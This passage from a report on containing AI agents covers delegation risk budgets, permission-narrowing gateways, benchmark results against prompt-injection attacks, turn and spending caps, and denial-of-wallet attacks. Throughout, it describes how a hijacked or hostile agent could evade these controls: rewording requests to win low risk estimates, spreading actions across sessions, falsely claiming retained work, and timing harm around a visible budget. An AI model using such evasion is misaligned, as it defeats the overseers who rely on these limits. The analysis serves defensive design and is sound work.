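A risk estimate can be right on average and still be too low for the actions that agents take. Suppose half of all branches are harmless and the other half each have a 1 percent chance of causing harm. A governor that estimates 0.5 percent for every branch is right on average. But a parent agent might finish the easy cases in the sandbox and request authority only for the difficult or suspicious ones. If those are the dangerous half, every authorised action has a risk of 1 percent while the governor deducts 0.5 percent. An allowance of 5 percent would then cover ten actions with a combined risk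 of up to 10 percent.

In a deep tree, this selection can happen at every level. If each of three levels passed on only the riskier half of its branches, and the average risk doubled each time, the branches that reached the governor would be eight times as risky as the average branch.

A related problem is that a parent that picks the lowest of 14 imperfect risk estimates will tend to pick a branch whose risk the governor has underestimated. A hijacked parent could exploit this by rewording a dangerous request until it got a low estimate. Wang's system doesn't penalize refused requests, so the parent could keep trying. A simple cap on the number of requests would help.

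Wang's condition deals with selection in principle, because the estimate must account for all the information used to choose the branch, but it is hard to meet in practice. Wang suggests testing the estimates under the deployed system's selection rules, but offers no method for producing valid estimates and warns that changed circumstances or a deliberate attack could make them wrong.

The amount of testing required is also a problem. To show with 95 percent confidence that a type of action causes harm less than once in 1,000 times, a developer would need about 3,000 trials without harm. The trials would also have to come from branches that the parent selected in the usual way. Running that many trials may be possible for routine refunds, but few companies will ever migrate a production database 3,000 times.

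### How authority spreads

Wang also calculates what happens when nobody keeps an allowance and authorised agents can authorise others. If each one starts *m* sandboxed agents on average, and each of those gains authority with probability *s*, then every authorised agent authorises *R* = *ms* others on average. If each starts three others, *R* is below 1 when, on average, fewer than a third of them gain authority.

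In this model, each authorised agent has the same chance *p* of causing the harm, independently of the rest, and the tree can grow to any depth. Let *h* be the chance that nothing in the tree causes harm. For that to happen, the first agent must do no harm, and neither must any branch below it. Each branch has the same chance *h* of being harmless, because it grows by the same rules as the whole tree. If the number of agents that each one authorises follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, this gives

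*h* = (1 − *p*) × exp(*R*(*h* − 1)).

Solving for *h* gives the chance of harm, 1 − *h*. The second column of the table shows Wang's figures for *p* = 0.005. The last column shows the risk if each agent were 500 times safer. Its middle figure is calculated from Wang's approximate formula.

| Average number of others each agent authorises (*R*) | Chance of harm, *p* = 0.005 | Chance of harm, *p* = 0.00001 |
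|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

All of these are calculations from a simplified model. Nobody has measured them in deployed agents.

When *R* is 0.6, the tree contains 2.5 authorised agents on average, so the total risk is about 2.5 times *p*. When *R* is 1.4, there is a 51.1 percent chance that authority keeps spreading forever, and a tree that never stops growing will eventually cause harm, however small the risk from each agent. Making each agent 500 times safer therefore barely lowers the total risk when *R* is 1.4.

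A depth limit is useful here because it ends every chain. Applying the same equation level by level, with *R* = 1.4 and *p* = 0.005, gives a risk of about 3.4 percent for a maximum depth of three and about 28 percent for a depth of ten. These depths count only agents that can act on the outside world, so a developer could keep chains of those agents short while letting sandboxed agents delegate much more deeply.

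The assumption that agents fail independently is doubtful, since agents that share a model often fail together. Wang adds a shared defect to the calculation. With a 2 percent chance of a defect that always causes harm, the risk for *R* = 0.6 rises from 1.23 percent to about 3.2 percent. Fixing the defect could bring the risk below 2 percent, but making the individual agents safer could not.

### Six ceilings and narrowing permissions

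Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, takes a more conventional approach in which most of the rules are fixed before the job starts. Every tool call passes through a gateway that the agents can't change. At the start of a session, the gateway receives a signed record of what the agents may do, along with ceilings on six things:

- the depth of delegation
- the total possible damage, measured by a score called the blast radius
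- the number of irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data that agents may handle
- the combination of actions from different domains
- the cost of computing

Permissions can only narrow as agents delegate. A sub-agent gets only the permissions that both its parent and its own role have, and it inherits every prohibition from either. Suppose a main agent can read files and send email, and it starts a helper whose role allows reading and deleting files. The helper can only read files, because its parent can't delete them and its own role doesn't include email. A child's ceilings can't be higher than its parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts toward them. Muruaga proves from these rules that an agent can never reach more than its parent could.

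The proof covers one agent at a time. If a parent starts ten helpers, each can reach no more than the parent, but the proof doesn't cover what the ten can do in total. To limit that total, the gateway also has to count all their actions against one shared limit, as a tree-wide budget does.

The blast-radius score runs from 0 to 1. The default weights are 0.4 for the number of people or systems affected, 0.4 for how hard the effect is to reverse and 0.2 for the sensitivity of the data. Muruaga's examples include 0.14 for an entry in a user's calendar, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.78 for an external email and 0.88 for a production database.

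By default, each agent's ceiling is 70 percent of its parent's. If the main agent has a ceiling of 1, a sub-agent at depth one has 0.7 and a sub-agent at depth two has 0.49. The sub-agent at depth two could still edit a team document, but neither sub-agent could send an external email or touch the production database. This is a good use of depth because the ceiling restricts what deeper agents can do, not only how many there are.

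The scores are much less convincing. Seven calendar entries add up to 0.98, more than a production database, yet almost any company would rather lose the calendar entries. If the budget adds scores together, a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't leave enough room between a nuisance and a disaster. Ethereum's experience with gas shows how attackers can exploit prices that are too low. Muruaga calls the scores illustrative, and a company could choose its own, but to reflect real losses it might have to score a production database thousands of times as high as a calendar entry.

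### Which checks blocked the attacks

Muruaga tested the system on published collections of attacks that use planted instructions to make an agent misuse its tools. For one collection, AgentDojo, the test software inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call, as though the model had obeyed the instructions, so the tests didn't depend on whether the model would fall for the attack.

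| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway | Main check that blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing data (InjecAgent) | 100% | 0% | Forbidden combinations of actions |
| Direct harm (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% | Forbidden combinations of actions |
| Sending out data or money (AgentDojo) | 75–100% | 0% | Forbidden combinations of actions |
| Deleting or destroying (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% | Comparison with the declared task |
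| Altering records or bookings (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% | Comparison with the declared task |

The most effective check looks for forbidden combinations. The gateway may allow an agent to read a confidential file or send an external email, but it refuses the email if the agent has already read the file in the same session. Another check compares each action with a list of what the task requires, which is written before the session starts.

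None of the results in the table come from counting depth. Muruaga tested the ceilings separately, with attacks such as a third transfer under a limit of two and an action beyond the maximum depth. The gateway blocked both. It also gave the expected answer in 99 scenarios that covered all of its checks, with chains of two to eight delegations. These tests show that the software follows its own rules, but they provide little evidence of how many realistic attacks a depth limit would stop.

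A comparison with Progent, another system that restricts agents' use of tools, supports this reading. Progent doesn't carry a cumulative budget down a chain of agents. With hand-written rules, it also blocked every attack in the AgentDojo comparison, and agents completed about as many tasks as with Muruaga's system.

The protection depends heavily on the list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from it, the success rate for stealing data in InjecAgent rose from zero to 39.9 percent. The 60.4 percent of direct-harm attacks that still succeeded needed only one action of a permitted type. Muruaga's system doesn't check the details of such an action for harm, so it can't by itself distinguish a real police tip from a false one. A limit of zero irreversible effects would have stopped both tips, provided the gateway classed submitting the form as irreversible.

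The checks also interfered with legitimate tasks. Across 949 combinations of a user's task and a planted attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed a person's approval, and by 8.6 points when approvals were simulated. Completion of banking tasks fell most under the stricter setting, from 68.8 percent to 50 percent, while completion of travel tasks barely fell with simulated approvals. A bank might accept that drop for an agent that can move money, but it would be hard to justify for one that only summarises documents.

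### Attacks that span sessions

Muruaga's threat model excludes attackers who operate across sessions. The gateway keeps a separate history of actions for each session, so an agent can read a confidential file in one session and email its contents in the next. Muruaga tested this attack, and the gateway let it through, as expected. This is a serious gap for long projects that agents continue from saved notes.

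Wang's guarantee also covers only one job at a time. If a company runs 100 independent jobs, each with a risk allowance of 1 percent, the chance of harm in at least one can reach 63 percent. It could be higher if the jobs aren't independent. A developer who splits one project into 100 sessions therefore needs a single allowance for the whole project. Muruaga suggests keeping a lasting record of which sessions belong together, but leaves that for future work.

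### What each kind of limit can get wrong

Call counts are easy to verify, since two auditors with the same log will get the same number, but a count doesn't measure how serious each call is.

A risk budget can distinguish between a search and a payment, but a mistake in it is harder to notice. If the governor underestimates every risk tenfold, its ledger will still add up. An attacker may also be able to influence the evidence behind an estimate. Muruaga's fixed scores avoid that problem because nothing an agent writes can change them during a session, but they can't reflect unusual circumstances.

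Counting irreversible actions by type falls somewhere in between. The gateway only has to recognise a payment, a disclosure or a permanent deletion, not estimate the probability of harm. It can still misclassify actions. In another set of Muruaga's tests, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because the software had labelled two data-export tools as ordinary writing tools. The server commands in Anthropic's report suggest that a gateway might also class a web request as harmless reading even if it exploits a flaw. Whether an action is reversible can also change. At PocketOS, one call deleted both the database and the backups that would have made the deletion reversible.

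Reversible actions can also be expensive. The DN42 agent could have switched off its rented machines at any time, so a cap on irreversible actions might never have stopped it. The spending and rental limits described earlier are still needed for losses of this kind.

Separate caps on irreversible actions contain serious harm much better than one cap on calls. Risk estimates help decide which actions need approval and which deserve the lowest caps, but there isn't yet enough evidence to trust them as a guarantee of total risk. For Wang's repair job, a developer could let sub-agents work freely in the sandbox within an ordinary spending cap, allow two deployments with approval for each, and forbid deletions in the live system. The deployment service should count deployments across the whole project, so that starting another agent or session doesn't allow two more.

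## Where should the numbers be set, and what do limits cost?

A developer can often choose a cap on irreversible actions from the job description, since an agent that repairs a service rarely needs more than two deployments. A cap on turns is harder to choose because legitimate runs of the same agent vary enormously in length, and the harness can't tell from the count alone whether a long run is a difficult job or a runaway.

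A common method is to record ordinary runs and set the limit at a high percentile of their lengths. The 95th percentile is the length that 95 percent of runs don't exceed, so a limit there stops one in twenty ordinary runs.

### Two limits compared

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from a week in June 2026. Half the sessions had 15 or fewer model calls (one per turn), and a tenth had more than 100.

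A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve, fits these figures well. If it matches the median and the 90th percentile, it puts the 75th percentile at 41 turns, and the measured value was 43. The limit at a given percentile is then

15 × e^(1.484*z*),

where *z* is 1.645 for the 95th percentile, 2.326 for the 99th and 3.090 for the 99.9th.

A runaway's duration also depends on how long a turn takes. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, and the average turn took 28 seconds. The table applies that average to 10,000 good runs.

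| Percentile | Turns allowed | Good runs stopped | Share of all turns spent on stopped runs | Longest possible runaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 170 | 500 | 25% | 80 minutes |
| 99th | 470 | 100 | 12% | 3.7 hours |
| 99.9th | 1,470 | 10 | 3% | 11.5 hours |

A limit of 170 stops only the longest 5 percent of good runs, but a quarter of the turns the developer pays for would go into jobs that the harness cuts off.

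Raising the limit to 470 turns lets 400 more of every 10,000 good runs finish. But each runaway can then take 300 more turns, and so will the 100 good runs that still reach the limit. At Zhu and colleagues' average of 11 cents per turn, 300 turns cost $33. If each extra finished job is worth $20 after paying for its remaining turns, the 400 jobs are worth $8,000. The higher limit then pays for itself unless there are more than about 140 runaways for every 10,000 good runs, a rate that would mean the developer has a bug to fix.

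That calculation covers only the cost of running the agent. The two limits give almost the same protection against serious harm, because even the lower one leaves a hijacked agent 155 spare turns on a typical 15-turn job.

Long jobs make this worse. At 28 seconds per turn, an eight-hour run needs about 1,000 turns. That is plausible, since one of the longest runs in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, took more than 1,000 steps. At an average of 1.2 tool calls per turn, the limit would have to allow about 1,200 calls for such a run to finish. A hostile agent could use any of those calls for harm, and the deletion at PocketOS took only one call.

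A developer can at least avoid giving every job the same limit as the longest job. Customer questions and overnight migrations should have separate limits, each based on records of that kind of job.

### How long agents run on real work

Most of the data comes from coding agents, but some comes from other kinds of work. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) examined Microsoft's workplace products, including an agent that researches questions in depth. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) covers a workshop where biology curators used Claude Code to look up terms and build data files. For unattended coding, *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions of agents that work on GitHub's servers.

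| Work measured | Unit | Typical length | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot (Liu and colleagues) | Session | Median of 13 tool calls and 4 minutes | A tenth exceed 111 calls; a tenth last about 3 hours or more |
| Claude Code and Codex (Zhu and colleagues) | One user request | Median of 2 tool calls and 38 seconds | 1 percent exceed 113 calls; 1 percent exceed 44 minutes |
| Claude Code and Codex (Zhu and colleagues) | Session | Median of 25 tool calls | 1 percent exceed 1,438 calls |
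| Microsoft's research agent (Arya and colleagues) | Session | Median of 13 model calls | 1 percent exceed 160 calls |
| GitHub's cloud agents (Richards and colleagues) | One execution | Average of 46 tool calls | No percentile given |
| Biology workshop (*Agents for Everyone*) | Session | Average of 38 tool calls | No percentile given |

The unit a limit counts matters as much as the number. OpenAI's default limit of ten turns usually covers the response to one user message, so it should be compared with the number of turns per request. In both the Copilot data and Zhu and colleagues' records, more than a tenth of requests took over ten turns. The default would therefore interrupt a busy user's ordinary coding work several times a day. It would also leave little room for Microsoft's research agent, which averages 9.4 model calls per request. Ten turns may be plenty for a customer-service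 agent that looks up an order and replies.

A limit of 25 turns would have stopped between 1 and 10 percent of the requests in Zhu and colleagues' data, but it would stop a larger share of longer tasks. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) had agents write and repair robot programs under a cap of 80 turns. The median Claude Code session took 31 to 47 turns, depending on the model, so a cap of 25 would have stopped more than half of the sessions. LangGraph counts graph steps instead of turns, so a limit of 25 there would allow only about a dozen model calls.

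Limits that restart with each message can also allow far more than their stated number. *TraceDance* (2026) reports that the average OpenClaw session in its collection had 10.7 incoming messages, of which users wrote 3.3. The harness generated the others, which included reminders and scheduled prompts. If every incoming message restarted the count, a limit of ten turns would allow about 107 in an average session.

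Elapsed time is a poor measure for a whole session because the agent spends most of it waiting for a person. Human thinking time made up 92 percent of session time in Zhu and colleagues' records. A time limit should count only the time when the model or its tools are running.

### What a turn cap costs in finished work

*Done, But Still Working* (2026) estimates the effect of a strict rule proposed by Gao and Peng, which ends a run at the 75th percentile of unrestricted run lengths. On five sets of coding runs with the model Qwen3.6-27B, the rule would have saved 13 to 21 percent of the cost but lowered the share of tasks solved by 8 to 16 percentage points. If the agent submitted its current code at the cap, the loss fell to at most 4.3 points for the same saving.

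Stopping a run as soon as its code first passed did better than a turn cap, which ends a run whether or not the code already works. It saved 26 to 31 percent and lost less than three points on those runs, though it lost 3.9 points on a fresh set of tasks.

Even a limit well above the typical run length can stop runs that would mostly have succeeded. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested how the wording of a task affects its cost, using five coding tasks whose median lengths ranged from 12 to 38 turns. A limit of 60 turns stopped 112 runs, and 108 of those finished successfully when repeated with a limit of 120. Runs with sparse instructions took more turns and hit the lower limit more often, so a tight limit may most affect users who describe their tasks briefly.

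Runaway agents also reach these caps. In one example from *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents on 3D scenes, an agent made twelve tool errors and checked its work thirteen times before the 80-step limit ended the run. It had placed none of the movable objects correctly. Another agent finished its task perfectly in 19 steps.

The number of repeated steps doesn't reliably show whether an agent is recovering from a mistake or stuck in a loop. Gharzeddine and Saab (2026), in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, let agents return to any earlier part of a task, with one limit on tool calls for each part and another for the whole job. Going back improved success in simulated households, where an agent may search the wrong room first. In crafting tasks with a fixed order of steps, it often added cost without improving success.

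Extra turns also don't reliably improve the work. In the robotics study, the model DeepSeek V4 took the most turns but improved its score by only 6 points after feedback, while GPT-6 Sol improved by 20 points in three-minute sessions.

### An attack that makes later calls dearer

Because each call resends the accumulated history, the input adds up quickly. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and every tool result adds *T*, then *N* calls process

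*NP* + *N*(*N* − 1)*T*/2

tokens of input, ignoring the model's own responses. With *P* and *T* both at 1,000, ten calls process 55,000 tokens and twenty process 210,000, nearly four times as many.

Cost rises less steeply in ordinary coding. *TurnCost* (2026) found that it grows roughly with the number of turns to the power 1.23, so doubling the turns multiplies the cost by about 2.3. By that rule, raising a limit from 170 turns to 470 allows 2.8 times the turns and 3.5 times the cost.

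*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this growth in a denial-of-wallet attack, which aims to run up the victim's bill. The attacker controls an outside tool that the agent already uses, such as a document search. The tool returns a plausible result padded with useless text and suggests looking at the next page. The harness keeps the result in the history, so the user pays for it again on every later call.

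The researchers ran 243 sessions, most of them attacks, with models from six families. In the worst session, the total input was 14,293 times the size of the first prompt. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive harmless one.

Before each new model call, their defence checks the size of the prompt, its growth since the previous call, the number of tool calls and the total cost. The researchers tried three settings on recordings of 41 multi-turn attacks.

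| Setting | Consecutive turns with tool calls | Calls per turn | Total calls | Attacks stopped by all four checks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 2 | 10 | 41 of 41 |
| Moderate | 5 | 3 | 15 | 41 of 41 |
| Relaxed | 10 | 5 | 30 | 41 of 41 |

The call limits contributed little to the perfect scores. In the reported breakdown, the growth check acted first in 40 of the 41 attacks and the size check in the other. When the researchers tested one attack of each of six types, removing the call limits changed nothing, while removing the growth check let five of the six run for two to four more turns, at 4 to 15 times the cost. The call limits were more useful against attacks that the researchers designed to stay below the growth check's threshold, acting first in four of the six tested.

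In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the moderate limits interrupted all 60 legitimate jobs at the sixth turn, although each job needed only 8 to 12 steps. The paper reports this test only for the moderate limits, but the strict setting would have stopped the jobs even earlier, and the relaxed cap of ten consecutive turns would probably have stopped some of the longer ones. Even the relaxed total of 30 calls is barely above the number in the median coding session in Zhu and colleagues' data.

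The researchers then changed the limit on consecutive turns so that it applied only when the history was also growing suspiciously. The defence still stopped all 41 attacks. The call limits no longer interrupted any of the 60 jobs, but the ten-cent spending cap stopped seven of them.

To reduce that loss, they tried raising the spending limit as the agent made progress. The agent started with ten cents, and the harness raised the limit to 13 and then 16 cents when separate software, rather than the model itself, confirmed that it had reached set milestones. Agents completed 22 of 24 tasks this way, compared with 13 of 24 under a fixed limit of ten cents. The average session cost 11.3 cents instead of 9.9, but the cost per completed task fell from about 18 cents to about 12.

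Some of the improvement may have come from the larger budget, since the comparison didn't include a fixed cap of 16 cents. The order of the runs also mattered. Fixed-cap agents succeeded in 4 of 12 tasks when they went first and in 9 of 12 when they went second, after the provider had stored some of the text and could process it more cheaply. Still, releasing an allowance in stages is a sensible design where software can check the milestones, such as a passing test or a file in the right format.

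### Delegating without a depth limit

Like a turn cap, a fixed depth limit can stop useful delegation while allowing pointless delegation. An agent reviewing a company's software might start a helper for each project, and each of those might start helpers for individual files. A maximum depth of one would block the file-level helpers but still let the first agent hand its entire job to a single helper.

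In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) propose a rule about how work is divided instead of a numeric limit. Their system, Lossless Context Management, runs inside a coding agent called Volt. Before a sub-agent can start another, it must fill in one field with the work it is handing over and another with the work it is keeping. If it can't specify what it is keeping, the harness rejects the request and tells it to do the work itself.

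The argument for the rule is that responsibility shrinks at every level. A sub-agent that must check 100 files might keep 20 and hand over 80, and the next might keep 20 and hand over 60. Eventually an agent gets a task too small to divide, so the chain ends without a fixed limit on its length. Ehrlich and Blackman report no runaway delegation in their evaluation and conclude that the rule is enough in practice.

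That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The evaluation used OOLONG, a benchmark in which agents classify and add up information from long texts, and none of the agents was trying to defeat the rule. The rule probably seldom applied, since Volt handled much of this work with a tool that sends each item to a model in a separate call, without starting a sub-agent.

The rule also exempts the first agent and read-only helpers that can't start others. A much larger gap is that it doesn't apply when an agent splits its work among parallel helpers. One of the system's parallel tools gives each helper the same tool, so a helper can split its work again. If every agent started two helpers this way, the number of agents would double at each level, and none would have had to say what it was keeping.

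A hostile agent could also write that it was keeping the final review and then delegate everything else. The paper doesn't describe a way to check whether such a statement is true. Even honest statements can allow very long chains, since an agent with 1,000 files could keep one and pass on 999, and the next agent could do the same. Because the rule relies on what the model writes, it can't contain an agent by itself. It seems useful against agents that delegate out of confusion, and a developer could combine it with a generous depth limit and a tree-wide budget.

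### Unfinished work and emptied budgets

A run stopped by a limit can still have succeeded. In *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write tools for finding software faults, 13 of the 300 selected pilot runs hit their spending limit but had output that passed. Keeping a stopped run's latest output preserves such work, as it did in the estimates for Gao and Peng's rule.

These are coding tests in which an unfinished file harms nobody. There is much less evidence about work with outside effects. *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution* describes lost results in one developer's program, but there seem to be no measurements of how often a limit leaves a database half changed or a customer charged without an order. Besides reserving a few calls for cleanup, developers can group related changes so that they all take effect or none do.

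An attacker may also want the agent to stop. Under a spending cap, according to Zhang and colleagues, a denial-of-wallet attack becomes a way to interrupt the victim's work. Of the 69 attack sessions for which they calculated a cost, 51 passed ten cents, so a cap at that level would have ended them. Their growth check has the same drawback, because it helped to stop 41 attacks and each of those sessions ended early. These experiments don't show how often real attackers do this.

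Shortening old tool results is a gentler defence because the agent can carry on. On tasks that required information from earlier steps, agents succeeded 10 out of 12 times with one provider and 11 out of 12 with another when the harness replaced old results with short factual summaries. When it deleted the old results, they succeeded only 2 out of 12 times with each provider. In a related set of tasks, keeping the full results raised the average cost by 21 to 36 percent.

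### Agents that can see their budget

Agents may work differently when the harness shows them how much of a limit they have used. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports a helpful effect from adding a count of used commands to each tool result, under a limit of 120. Without the count, agents tended to use all 120 commands exploring and submit nothing.

A visible count doesn't always have that effect. *CodeClash* (2025), a coding competition between models, shows agents their step count and spending at every turn. Some models still often use all 30 turns, though agents almost never reach the $1 spending limit.

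Neither observation comes from a controlled comparison of the same agents with and without the count. Anthropic's warning that a model may decline a task when its budget looks too small suggests the opposite problem also occurs. There is little evidence on whether agents skip tests or safety checks as the limit approaches. Recordings of old runs can't answer the question, because a message about the budget changes what the agent does afterwards. Researchers would have to run the same tasks with and without the message and check the quality of the work as well as whether the agent finished.

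Showing the count has a further disadvantage for containment, because a hostile agent could use it to decide when to act or when to pass its work on. This is a reason to make the enforced limit independent of the displayed one, but probably not a reason to hide the count from every agent.

### People who raise the limit

Doubling the turn limit in the study of task wording was reasonable, because 108 of the 112 interrupted runs then finished. But a person who sees results like that will learn to click "continue" without checking the run.

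Suppose there are ten runaways for every 10,000 good runs. With a turn limit at the 95th percentile of good runs, a person would receive 510 requests for more turns, 98 percent of them from good runs. At the 99.9th percentile, there would be 20 requests, half of them from runaways. The higher limit lets each runaway continue for hours longer, but it makes each request much more informative.

Data is lacking on how people handle an agent's requests for more turns. The closest evidence concerns permission for individual actions. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its responses to their messages, compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving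 each step to watching for trouble. That can work for someone at a keyboard, but nobody is watching an overnight job until the agent asks for more turns. The request should therefore include the agent's most recent actions and errors, so that the person has more to judge than the number of turns requested.
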